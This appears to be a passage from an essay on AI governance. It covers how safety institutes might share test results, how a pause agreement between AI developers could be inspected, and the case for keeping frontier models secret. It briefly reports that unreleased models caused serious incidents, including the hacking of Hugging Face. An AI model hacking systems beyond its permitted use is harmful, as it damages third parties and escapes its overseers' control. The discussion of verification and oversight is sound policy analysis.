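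Thurnherr recommends that institutes keep such results from the wider international network until the model is released, though they might share them with a trusted ally. After release, the results are less sensitive, and institutes can decide case by case whether to share them. General standards for testing and managing risk are safe to share at any time. This advice leaves a gap for internal models that are never released, because sharing their results never becomes safer.

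Companies may also tell a regulator less after it leaks. Thurnherr warns that companies might withhold information the law doesn't require them to provide, and that an institute may not know what to ask for. Compulsory reporting solves only part of this problem, because a company can comply with a short, vague summary. Licensed testing organisations could also pass information between rivals, because an evaluator who has worked inside two competing companies may find it hard to forget which approach worked, even if they keep every document confidential.

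### How much an inspector needs to see

An agreement to pause or slow down needs more than reports. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has argued that companies joining a pause would need a credible way to show they were complying. The company offered the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

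*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why arms control agreements are hard to reach. Inspectors must see enough to be confident that a state is keeping its word, but what they see may also help a rival attack or overtake that state. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two will keep arming, even though both would prefer a treaty.

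One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein had to admit United Nations inspectors to prove that he had given up his banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security forces that protected him, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' buildings. Full cooperation might have proved that the weapons were gone, but it would also have made his government easier to attack.

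In a simplified example, two AI developers have agreed to pause. A developer that secretly carries on gains 10 if inspectors miss it and loses 20 if they catch it, so it will keep to the agreement only if inspectors would catch at least a third of violations. The pause is worth 6 to each developer. Inspections that catch every violation would expose secrets worth 12, and less thorough inspections would expose proportionately less. Each developer will therefore accept inspections that catch up to half of all violations, and the pause will hold if inspections catch between a third and a half.

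If the secrets were worth 24 instead of 12, neither developer would accept inspections that caught more than a quarter of violations. A detection rate that low would not deter cheating, so the pause would fail. A harsher penalty for cheating, or a way of inspecting that exposed less secret information, could save the agreement.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used the second approach. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. Without touring the production lines, they checked the sealed containers that came out and could X-ray part of them to make sure they did not hold a banned missile resembling a permitted one. AI is harder to inspect this way because a trained model is a file that someone can copy, so it does not have to leave through a factory gate as a missile does.

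At the other extreme, evaluators with employee-like access could see a company's capability, its precautions and whether it had really stopped. They could also report a breach quickly, which matters a great deal to a rival deciding whether to stop too. But they would see nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Within one country, a company can sue an evaluator who talks. A Chinese developer would have no such protection against American inspectors, nor would an American developer against Chinese inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe between states.

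### Proving one fact about a training run

Researchers have proposed ways to verify a limited claim without showing anyone the model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a method for checking that nobody is using a set of AI chips for a large, undeclared training run. (Chinchilla is an AI model that Google DeepMind built in 2022.) In outline, it works like this:

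1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights it is working on, like the hashes Anthropic published for its Mythos findings.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every declared run, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer must show which declared run each chip's hash came from.
4. To check that the records are genuine, a computer that both sides trust repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of training. It starts from one saved copy and checks that it arrives at the next.

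The inspectors learn whether the hashes and records match, and roughly how much computing each run used. The weights and data can stay in the developer's building.

Random checks are much better at ruling out a big training run than a small experiment. If a secret run used 5% of the chips, inspecting 60 chips at random would find at least one of the chips it used about 95% of the time. If it used only one chip in a thousand, the same inspection would miss it 94% of the time.

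Several practical problems remain. The chips need logs that their owners can't alter, and inspectors need to know where all the chips are, since a secret data centre would escape the scheme. Repeating a calculation on different hardware also gives slightly different results because of rounding, so the check has to allow some error, which a cheater might exploit. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested further checks on training records, using a model's tendency to remember data it has just seen. The checks caught every type of forgery known from earlier research, but the models tested were small.

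A stricter technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would remove the need for a trusted computer. It lets one party prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly while revealing nothing else about the calculation. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for training an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, and each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, one step for a trillion-parameter model would take nearly three years on the same equipment, and training takes many thousands of steps.

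Both techniques were research prototypes when these papers appeared, and neither had verified a frontier training run. Even a perfect version would verify how much computing power a developer used more easily than how capable its model was. Computing power was a reasonable proxy for capability in 2023, when Shavit wrote, but it has since become a poorer one. Two rivals could therefore prove to each other that neither had started a large training run and still not know whose model was more capable.

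### Telling no one

One argument for complete secrecy is the risk of theft. A stolen model comes without the restrictions its developer placed on it, and the thief may take much less care. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and screening of staff. Every inspector or official who gets access is another person to screen. Publicity also gives thieves a reason to target a model. Thurnherr notes that a leaked estimate of how useful a model would be for a particular crime could encourage somebody to steal it.

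Trade secrets are a second reason for secrecy, and they are hard to separate from safety. Explaining how a company controls a model often reveals how the company built it, and research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful. Even a rumour of a result can prompt a rival to start work, as the rumour about the Millennium Prize problems did at OpenAI.

The start of the chatbot race gives some support to the argument that rivals react less to an unreleased model than to a popular product. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and by March 2023 both Google and Anthropic had released chatbots of their own. Competitors already knew that such systems were possible, and Google had built some itself.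 Seeing the public's enthusiasm changed their behaviour. But Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by only a few months, because another company was free to release first.

Keeping a model secret does not prevent accidents inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If a company underestimates the danger of a secret model, nobody outside can correct it. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. If those employees are right, a company that tells no one about a dangerous model leaves the decision about whether to stop to the executives,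 who are the least likely to do so.

A powerful model is also hard to keep secret while it is in use. Some insiders would like companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and offer outsiders only products for business, science and mathematics. But impressive results would still show rivals that a strong model existed, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. Staff talk too, and so many spoke to Mills that competitors now know Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models in reserve. They don't know how strong those models are or how well the two companies control them, so a rival that tends to assume the worst can still do so.
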